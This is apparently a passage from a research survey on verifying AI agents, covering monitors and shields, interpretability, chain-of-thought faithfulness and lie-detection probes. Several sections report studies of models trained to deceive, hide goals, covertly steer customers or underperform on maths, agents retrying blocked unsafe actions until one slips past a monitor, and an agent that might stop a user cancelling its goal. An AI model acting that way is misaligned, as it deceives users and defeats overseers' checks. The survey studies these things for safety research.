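These shortcuts work only for widening a condition in a single plan. For an arbitrary change to one agent's plan, rechecking the same kind of requirement was about eight times faster than starting again, but in the worst case it would be no faster.

### Further training of neural networks

Gordon's method depends on knowing which transitions an adjustment affects. A training step on a neural network typically changes a large share of its weights, and each weight can affect the network's response to many inputs.

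In December 2000, a NASA-sponsored workshop was already discussing how to verify systems that learn. Pecheur, Visser and Simmons (2001), in *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems*, report three options for a system that keeps learning after deployment. Engineers could verify it continually, prove that its learning method can never take it out of a safe region, or certify a whole class of systems that are safe whatever data they learn from. The participants agreed that the problem was very hard and that they didn't know what to require. For example, a system adapting to broken hardware may be briefly unsafe, so a realistic requirement might give it a fixed number of seconds to recover. The participants also knew that neural networks can forget old responses, especially when new training data is unrepresentative.

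Language models have a similar weakness. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and customers often fine-tune them, or train them further, for their own purposes. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of its refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened refusals, though less. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code.

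Those models are old, and the evidence that they would refuse came from tests rather than proofs. Still, the results suggest that a table like the one above would be hard to write for fine-tuning, because even harmless data can undo a behaviour that earlier tests had confirmed. Developers therefore have to repeat their safety tests after each round of training. This is the first of the workshop's three options, with tests in place of proofs.

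When a network is small enough to verify, part of an old proof can carry over. The example network described earlier computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, and its output must not exceed 1.5. Suppose further training gives the two terms new weights a and b:

y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

At most one term is non-zero for any x, and neither maximum exceeds 1. The requirement therefore holds as long as neither a nor b exceeds 1.5, which engineers can check by reading the two numbers. In larger networks, a verifier can reuse the way it split the old problem into cases, as Shubham Ugare and colleagues did in 2023. Their method made typical rechecks a few times faster, a modest gain compared with Gordon's best results.

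Gordon asked whether a result verified for an agent still holds after the agent changes. The same question has returned in learning-based AI, but the earlier answers apply only in part because they relied on small, local changes to a plan with named states.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A more theoretical difficulty arises if an AI system designs its own successor and wants to prove it trustworthy. Suppose the system acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, and that will choose actions the first system hasn't yet considered. To approve this successor in advance, the system has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Writing □P for "T proves P", it needs

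□P → P

for every statement P of the form "this action is safe". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P. The system could therefore approve its successor only if it could already prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. Logicians have a standard technique for constructing such self-referring sentences. The argument then has four steps:

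1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because it can verify its own proofs, so it proves P.
2. T is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. If T also proves □P → P, it can combine the two and prove □L → P, which is equivalent to L.
4. T has now proved L, so by step 1 it proves P.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this as an obstacle to self-improving AI. A system can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

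The obstacle from Löb's theorem applies only when a system has to trust proofs it hasn't seen. Gordon's agents avoid it because they check a finite plan directly. A system could also check each of its successor's proofs as it arrives, but it would have to keep running to do so. Developers have no proof that a language model's decisions are safe, so the theorem doesn't explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals.

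### Shields for learning agents

The workshop's third option, a system that is safe whatever it learns, is possible if a separate component blocks unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call this component a *shield*. A program computes the shield before training from a safety formula and a simplified model of the environment, and the shield stays in place during training and use.

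The program treats the problem as a game. At each turn, the environment can do anything the model allows, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the formula is ever violated. The program finds every state from which the agent can guarantee that it never loses, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set. The shield therefore has to intervene early. For example, it must brake a car heading for a cliff while the car can still stop before the edge.

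One of the examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened or closed, must stay that way for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Opening the valve can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the shield stops the agent from opening it above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the agent may reopen it, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Within these limits, the agent can learn to save heating energy. Computing the shield took less than a second.

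A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. With the second method, the agent never experiences the results of unsafe actions and may never learn to avoid them, so engineers can't remove the shield after training. In a driving simulation, an agent without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster.

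The guarantee has no time limit and doesn't depend on how the network works, but it holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the program counts this as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. A burst pipe, for example, could switch off the tank's protection.

Like a reward machine, the shield needs a labelling function. In another test, the agent played a submarine video game from screen images alone, but the shield got its information about depth, oxygen and rescued divers from the game's simulator.

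### Rules for language-model agents

Engineers have no model adequate for computing a shield for a language-model agent, so runtime monitors for such agents mostly apply rules to one action at a time. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing these rules. In the paper's example, a user often sends money to a son called Bob but may also know other people with that name.

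| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to make a transfer |
| Check | The recipient is not a family member |
| Response | Ask the user to confirm |

A rule can also stop the agent, take a different action, or have the language model reconsider. Ordinary program code applies the rule, so it takes effect whatever the model's reasoning was, and applying it takes milliseconds. Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in tests with simulated robots, and all traffic violations in driving tests. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. In the robot tests, about 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

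Unlike a shield, such a rule doesn't look ahead. A rule can stop a car that comes within n metres of an obstacle, but whoever writes it must choose an n large enough for the car to brake. A shield's designer gets that distance from the model.

Dantas and colleagues describe several other monitors, and their guarantees differ:

| Monitor | How it works | What it guarantees | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
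| AgentSpec | Applies written rules before an action runs | The agent can't carry out an action covered by a rule until the monitor has applied that rule | The next action |
| VeriGuard | Generates a policy program and proves it correct before use, then checks actions against it | The policy program meets its formal specification | Each action as it comes |
| Agent-C | Restricts the model's output while the model is producing it | Each tool call obeys a temporal formula, such as logging in before reading data | The calls so far and the next one |
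| ProbGuard | Uses records of past runs to estimate the chance of a future violation | A statistical limit on the error of its estimates | About 16 seconds ahead in a driving test, with no false alarms |

VeriGuard comes closest to the classical approach, but its proof covers the monitor's policy, not the agent's choices, and someone has to fix that policy in advance. ProbGuard trades certainty for predictions that reach further ahead. In household tasks it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of its tasks. Its estimates are only useful if future runs resemble the recorded ones, and they may not if the agent is trained further.

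### Blocked actions and finished tasks

People who use an agent want the whole task done without a violation. Dantas and colleagues measure this with the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly and without a violation / all tasks

In one 2026 study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling customer transactions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often tried other unsafe actions instead of finishing the task in a permitted way.

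A monitor with a high blocking rate can still let an unsafe action through if the agent keeps trying. Suppose the monitor has a 94% chance of catching each unsafe attempt, independently of the others. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Over fifty attempts, it is about 95%. Even if the monitor catches every attempt, the agent may not finish its task.

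Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents cope badly with being blocked because refusals may be rare in their training data, though no study has tested this. A block would then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake, which would make the situation even less familiar. Results on imitation learning show that when errors compound this way, their number can grow with the square of the task's length. At a 1% error rate per step, a 20-step task would have about 0.2 errors on average without compounding, but up to about 4 with it.

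The study is limited to one benchmark and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and stronger models might find a permitted route more often. Agent-C's results show that enforcement doesn't have to reduce the number of finished tasks. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%, because it makes the model replace a forbidden call with a permitted one. Similarly, a shield always leaves the agent at least one safe action. But the shield enforces only safety properties, so an agent could obey it forever without finishing anything.

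Other benchmarks show a similar gap, though the figures differ. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following every safety rule. In another, an agent built with safety in mind came much closer to doing both.

The evidence for most claims about these monitors is weak. Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from their 38 studies on GRADE, a scale from medical research. They rated two claims Moderate and seven Very Low, a rating which means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The grading was generous, because every claim started at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. The finding about blocked actions and unfinished tasks and the claim that monitors can achieve full compliance in restricted settings were both rated Very Low.

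One of the two Moderate claims is that none of 16 agents tested in 2024 scored above 60% on a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases. The other concerns only the syntax of temporal formulas, which language models get right more than 90% of the time. One person chose the studies for the review, and three of its authors later found 11 relevant papers that it had left out.

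## Reading what an agent believes and why it acts

A runtime monitor can block an action without showing why the agent chose it. To repair the agent, an engineer also needs to know what it believed and which goal it was pursuing. A BDI agent stores its beliefs and goals under readable names. Luckcuck and colleagues describe how a rover patrolling a nuclear waste store could use them to explain its actions. Suppose the rover is driving to waypoint B but goes to C instead. If the operator asks why, the software can report that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not hit obstacles, because it has a record of the belief and of the plan that the belief triggered. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The software then tries out the instruction without moving the rover and reports what prevented it, for example that X is too close to a storage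 drum.

### How MYCIN answered "why?"

Programs answered such questions before BDI agents existed. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked for rules whose conclusions named an organism, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. If it needed a fact that no rule could supply, it asked the doctor. It recorded every goal in a tree, with the rules it had tried and why any had failed.

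In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY instead of answering, the program moves one step up the tree and prints the rule that needs this fact, rule 037. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the infection also started outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale up to 1) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up another step, to rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree to show how MYCIN established a fact. The program cites rule 027 for the organism's ability to live with or without oxygen, and the doctor's answer to question 11 for its being gram-negative.

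Programmers built every rule from about 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into English, including new ones, without anyone writing a separate explanation. The rule it printed was also the rule it used, so deleting rule 037 would remove both the inference and its explanation.

### Rules without their reasons

William Clancey ran into the limits of such explanations when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, which first appeared in 1983, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason for it, because nobody had put that into the program. If only tetracycline could save a child, the doctor would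 need to know that the risk was stained teeth to decide whether to break the rule.

A printed rule could also mislead. One rule about alcoholic patients first checks that the patient is over 17. Its author apparently included this check only so that the program could assume that a child was not an alcoholic, but it looks like a medical criterion. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so the order of its questions looked more meaningful than it was. The 0.8 in rule 037 is also ambiguous, because such numbers combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider.

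MYCIN's trace accurately showed which rules the program had used, but it couldn't show whether those rules were right. Clancey once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later wrote that it would have been more accurate to call them representations of what three doctors knew.

### When is a message sincere?

Reading an agent's beliefs is harder when somebody else built the agent. In the 1990s researchers designed standard languages so that agents from different organisations could work together. The best known were KQML and the language of the standards body FIPA. Each message carried a label such as "tell", "inform" or "request", and the standards defined the labels by the mental states of the sender and receiver. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, quote a 1994 definition of "tell". Before a sender S tells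 a receiver R that X is true, this must hold:

bel(S, X) ∧ know(S, want(R, know(R, bel(S, X))))

In words, S believes X, and S knows that R wants to know that S believes it.

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked how an independent observer could determine whether a program obeys such a definition. This is the *conformance problem*. Checking a message's format is trivial, but checking its sincerity requires a way to tell when a program believes something. Vieira and colleagues give the example of an old program that engineers have wrapped in software so that it can exchange messages with agents. Suppose a stock-control program wrapped in this way sends the message that 200 units are in the warehouse. No definition specifies when such a program believes this, so nobody can show whether it has obeyed the standard.

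Vieira and colleagues solved the problem for agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language. An AgentSpeak agent has an explicit belief store, so there is a precise definition of when it believes something. Their solution doesn't cover the stock-control program.

### Knowledge without a belief store

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, proposed a more general repair. It replaces belief with a notion of knowledge that theorists use for networks of computers. A program's *local state* consists of the point it has reached in its code and the current values of its variables. Two situations are indistinguishable to the program if its local state is the same in both. The program knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every situation that it can't distinguish from the present one. A program may then send "inform φ" only if it knows φ:

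do(inform φ) → Kφ

A program might have only one variable, x, which is 1 when a door is open and 0 when it is closed. When x is 1, the program can't distinguish a rainy day from a dry one. The door is open in both situations, so the program knows that the door is open and is allowed to report it. But the program doesn't know whether it is raining, so it isn't allowed to report rain, even on a rainy day.

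This definition applies to any program whose states an engineer can describe, with or without a belief store. Wooldridge's example is an eight-line program that counts x up from 5 and informs another agent that x is greater than 6 once this is true. He outlines a proof that the program obeys the rules, using the principle that a program knows the values of its own variables. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later showed how to check such requirements automatically with model checking.

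The repair has several drawbacks. If the door sensor can stick, x can be 1 while the door is closed, so the program no longer knows that the door is open. What a program knows therefore depends on which situations the engineer's model includes. A program also can't know anything false, because the present situation is one of those in which φ must be true. A sender that passes on a wrong reading breaks the rule whether or not it means to deceive.

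The biggest problem for safety is that a program can carry information without using it. Wooldridge notes that a program can know φ without storing it in a database or in a variable of its own. A program that writes the temperature to a log and never reads the log still counts as knowing the temperature, even though it would act the same without that information. Mathematical truths hold in every situation, so every program counts as knowing all of them, including the factors of numbers that no computer has factorised.

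Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, proposed writing agents with explicit beliefs and obligations. Shoham also quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held that ascribing a belief to a machine is useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. Wooldridge's definition makes such ascriptions precise but doesn't ensure that they are useful in this sense.

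Other researchers stopped using mental states to define messages. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) argues that definitions based on belief don't suit agents whose internal representations are hidden, and favours defining a message by the commitments it creates or changes. The message about 200 units, for example, might commit the warehouse's owner to honour an order for them. An outsider can check that commitment from public records, but can't learn from it whether the program was sincere.

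### Message standards that leave sincerity out

The main standards for today's language-model agents don't require agents to be sincere. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how an agent connects to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) specifies how agents contact each other. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts FIPA's formal logic with MCP and A2A, which leave the language model to interpret messages. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes both generations of protocols as good at standardising the "envelope" of a message but not its meaning.

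*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared 18 current protocols. Most had increasingly mature rules for delivering and formatting messages, but little support for clarifying requests or checking that agents understood them the same way. For example, a protocol can deliver the request "Book a flight to Springfield" correctly but have no built-in way for the receiving agent to ask which Springfield the sender means.

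Under these standards, a message that a backup is complete is valid whether the sending agent checked the backup, guessed, or had evidence that it failed. Dropping the old requirement was partly sensible, because nobody could enforce it and its formal vocabularies took a lot of work to maintain. But agents now act on each other's messages, so someone still has to find out whether the sender's internal state supports what it reports.

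### What a probe can and cannot show

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every piece of text. A *probe* tests whether these numbers contain a particular fact. To build one, researchers collect inputs labelled with the fact, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations h, usually by a weighted sum:

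prediction = g(W·h + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and g turns the result into a probability. If the probe predicts a label well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the label.

This is close to Wooldridge's idea of knowledge, and it has the same weakness. A language model's state normally includes all the text it has received, so it would count as knowing anything the text determines, such as whether the number of letters in it is prime. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that early work mostly assumed that a network uses the information a probe finds.

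Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain how a successful probe can mislead. It may detect something that merely accompanies the fact, or information left over from earlier processing that later layers ignore. A powerful probe may also learn to work out the answer by itself. To test for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and calculate its *selectivity*:

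selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones provides little information about the network. Making the mapping more flexible doesn't help, because a 2025 result cited by Barez and colleagues shows that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of the researcher's choice.

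To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it. *Amnesic probing* removes the direction w that the probe relies on:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The network continues from h′, and researchers check whether its output gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used this method to remove properties such as part of speech from a language model, and found that a high probe score did not mean the model used the property to predict words.

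The output may stay the same because the network has a second copy of the information, or change because the removal damaged something else. *Activation patching* instead copies activations from one run into another. For example, researchers can copy the activations that seem to encode "plural" from a run on "The keys" into a run on "The key". If "are" then becomes more likely than "is", the copied activations affected the model's prediction of the verb.

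### Features and circuits

A probe can look only for a property that a person has already named, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* looks for properties without labels. Researchers need such a tool because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have units, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. The autoencoder tries to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of directions d, using only a few at a time:

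h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths z, so most strengths are zero for any given input. People or language models then examine the texts on which a direction is strongly active and label it, for example as "Texas". Researchers call these directions *features*, and by 2024 could extract them from models with billions of parameters.

The features are less stable than MYCIN's rules. Barez and colleagues list several faults, including features that never become active, duplicate each other, or change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The labels are people's summaries of examples, so Clancey's remark about his printout applies to them too.

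*Circuit tracing* tries to show how features combine to produce an output. It replaces some of the network's components with an approximation made of sparse features. Researchers then run the approximation on one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones. For a single path from feature s to feature t, the influence is

influence = zₛ × (rₜ · J wₛ)

Here zₛ is the strength of the earlier feature, wₛ is the direction it adds to the activations, J describes how the layers in between transform that direction, and rₜ is the direction the later feature responds to. Researchers keep the strongest links and draw them as a graph. Then they change the corresponding features in the original network to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

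In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and applied this method to its answer. The graph led from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had used "Texas" as an intermediate step.

Such a graph resembles MYCIN's tree of goals, but it describes an approximation of the network on one prompt. The method also holds fixed the network's *attention*, which determines which earlier words influence each position, so the graph doesn't explain why the network attended to the words it did.

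Another approach, even closer to MYCIN's WHY command, is to train a second language model to read a model's activations and answer questions about them in English. But the second model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and guess a plausible answer from that. Recent studies cited by Barez and colleagues found this kind of shortcut to be severe and widespread.

Researchers can also train a network to be readable from the start. One method sets most of the weights to zero, in some cases more than 99%, which leaves much smaller circuits. These networks perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and it is still hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

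### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network can also help engineers prove something about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove lower limits on the accuracy of small networks trained to find the largest of several numbers.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possibilities, or about 17 million, and with ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸. Suppose researchers discover that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can then check, for each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, that the network attends more to the larger one, and calculate limits on the effect of everything else. The number of pairs does not depend on the length of the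 input.

Gross and colleagues created 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends judging explanations by such proofs. A vague or false explanation produces a weak guarantee or a long proof, however convincing it sounds.

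The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. An explanation usually treats small, irregular effects in the network as noise. These effects may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof that doesn't explain them must allow for the worst case, in which they all push towards the wrong answer, so the guarantee weakens as they add up. The method also needs a precise definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give when the task is finding the largest of four numbers and much harder for most tasks people give to language models.

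### Does written reasoning drive the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This looks like MYCIN's trace, but the rule that MYCIN printed was part of the program, whereas a chain of thought is text that the network generates. The text can still affect the answer, because the model reads it while generating the rest. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four standard tests of whether it does:

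| Change to the reasoning | Expected result if the answer depends on it |
|---|---|
| Ask for an answer without the reasoning | The answer often changes |
| Insert a mistake | The answer changes |
| Rephrase it without changing the meaning | The answer stays the same |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | The answer often changes |

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers shortened Claude models' reasoning, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that such experiments gave evidence of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models. It also cites a 2026 finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. However, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of written reasoning to task difficulty.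 It plants errors in the reasoning and measures how they affect what the model writes next.

Other experiments test whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one option, such as a note that an expert chose C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the rate at which reasoning models acknowledged such hints was often below 20%. Models trained to reason do better on this test than models without that training. *Lie to Me* notes that one comparison showing this used only hints about the user's opinion, on one set of questions.

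*Position* (2026) describes a test of the reasons a model gives for its actions. Suppose an agent refuses to delete a file and writes that it refused because the file has no backup. Researchers then repeat the request with a backup in place. If the agent still refuses, the missing backup was not decisive, although it may have been one of two sufficient reasons. Developers can train models to pass this test, which would make the models' stated reasons better predictors of their behaviour.

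Written reasoning is therefore most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. It is much weaker evidence that a motive was absent, since leaving a motive out of the text may not hurt the model's performance.

### Detecting lies from internals

To detect a lie, researchers have to solve Wooldridge's problem for a neural network. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the claim or learned to say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

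They then trained 13 models of their own. One type assumes that the user is female. When it translates a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, it uses feminine word endings and cites the user's gender in its reasoning. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. The hidden belief also affects a separate task, so the model has learned more than to deny having this information.

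Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. Two were probes, one used the probabilities of yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, and one was a language model that read the written reasoning. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest, so guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers instructed the original models to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the specially trained models, those scores fell to 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65, while the detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82.

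That last result is partly circular. To show that a model believes something it denies, researchers already need some way to detect the lie. Cooney and colleagues confirmed the beliefs by reading the models' reasoning, so they tested only models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also re-examined a 2025 probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected how the released code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

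Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results four months later with larger probes and more training data. They avoid a general theory of belief and accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement:

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's input contains clear evidence for the statement | A tool reports that a test failed |
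| The model asserts the statement when nothing pushes it to deny it | It chooses B ten times out of ten, but C after a hint |
| The model could do well in training only by absorbing the statement | Researchers trained it to pursue a hidden goal |

Clear evidence in the input is close to Wooldridge's idea of carrying information. Researchers can check for it without examining the model, so Hollinsworth and colleagues could collect 163,016 labelled conversations and reuse them for different models. They trained probes on these conversations, then tested the probes on models whose lies can't be identified from the text alone.

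The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 50%. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that both sets of conversations had the same structure. The probe reached 99.5%. No monitor that reads only the text could do this reliably, because the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from the other.

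Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five, 81% and 83% for two with a secret about gender, and 63% for one that deliberately did badly at maths. A much simpler method measured how likely the model was to admit the lie when asked whether it had answered truthfully. It did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

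Researchers also tested the probes on agents that had received a hidden side task along with their ordinary work. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probe reached 98.7% on one collection of tasks, versus 97.7% for the strongest monitor that used only the agent's actions, and it took far less compute to run. The monitors weren't given the agent's system prompt or reasoning, so the probe may have had access to information they lacked.

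A probe can also miss a danger. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The model behaved normally with users of the free service, and when it denied the same goal to them, the probe caught only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this setting the model may "believe" it has no such goal. They give a similar explanation for the maths model and support it with other tests, including one in which the probe's score rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. These explanations are plausible, but they bring back the circularity, because without an independent test of belief, one can always explain a missed falsehood by saying that the model believed it.

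Other studies suggest that probes depend heavily on their training examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained a probe that scored 0.999 on clean data, then tested such probes on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English. The probes were fragile, so the researchers trained new ones on data that included some of these styles. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes on ten sets of deceptive answers and argues for choosing probes to suit particular kinds of deception.

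A reliable detector would help engineers test whether a learning-based agent knowingly chose harm. AJPF can already check this for a BDI agent. So far, probes are good enough to flag suspicious actions for review, but not to certify that an agent is honest.

### An old question with new methods

The conformance problem has returned as lie detection, with the same logical structure. In both, an observer has a program and a message, wants to know whether the program's state supports the message, and counts a false report of that state as failure. Learning didn't create this difficulty, since Wooldridge was already asking about programs without a belief store. Today's language models are an extreme case of the stock-control program.

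MYCIN's explanation problem has returned only in part. People still want to know why a system reached a conclusion, but MYCIN's builders had chosen the goals and rules that appeared in its explanations. Interpretability researchers first have to discover what the parts of a network represent, then test their hypotheses by intervening on the network, much as biologists do with cells. The logic-based tradition had no counterpart to this work because builders defined what their variables meant. The search for unknown mechanisms is therefore better described as a new science than as the old explanation problem.

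Barez and colleagues point to related work from the 1990s that grouped the internal states of small recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time, and described the networks' behaviour as finite-state machines. A model checker could search such a machine for violations, but the result would apply to the network only to the extent that the machine described it correctly.

The new methods might even recover knowledge that MYCIN never had. A language model trained on medical texts has probably learned that tetracycline stains children's teeth. Researchers could look for that fact in the model's activations, then remove it to see whether the model still advises against the drug for children.

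## When an agent should keep or drop a goal

An engineer who can read an agent's goals still has to decide how readily the agent should drop them. An agent that drops a goal at the first distraction gets nothing done, while one that never drops a goal keeps working after the task has become pointless. Researchers who built logic-based agents studied this as a question about intention.

Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) quote his later example of playing basketball in the afternoon. A person's desire to play competes with their other desires. Once they intend to play, the matter is settled, and they normally stop weighing the pros and cons.

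Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined precisely when an agent can drop a goal. As Wooldridge (1994) summarises the definition in *Cohen and Levesque*, an agent has a *persistent goal* φ if it wants φ to become true, believes that φ isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes either that φ has come true or that it never will. An intention is a persistent goal to perform an action knowingly, which rules out doing it by accident.

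An agent can expect a side effect without intending it. For example, someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt without intending the pain. If the patient also intended the pain, they would see an anaesthetic as a setback and try again to feel pain.

### Three commitment strategies

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defined three strategies that differ in when the agent gives up an intention. Suppose a user has ordered a pump and a warehouse robot is on its way to fetch it.

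| Strategy | The robot keeps its intention until | Another robot takes the last pump | The user cancels the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has delivered the pump | It keeps looking | It delivers the pump |
| Single-minded | It believes that, or no longer believes delivery is possible | It stops | It delivers the pump |
| Open-minded | It believes it has delivered the pump, or no longer has the goal | It stops | It stops, if the cancellation removes the goal |

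In simplified form, the single-minded rule is

I(F φ) U (B φ ∨ ¬B(possibly F φ))

A single-minded robot keeps its goal after the cancellation because the pump is still on the shelf, so delivery is still possible. An open-minded robot also stops when the pumps run out, because in this logic an agent can't have a goal that it believes is impossible. But the rule doesn't specify who may remove a goal. A programmer has to add that a message from the person who placed the order removes it but a message from a passer-by doesn't.

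The programmer could instead keep the single-minded strategy and change the goal to "deliver the pump while the order is open". A cancellation would then make the goal impossible, and the robot would stop. This is safe for a robot with a fixed library of plans, but an agent that can invent its own plans might discover that it can achieve the goal by preventing the user from cancelling.

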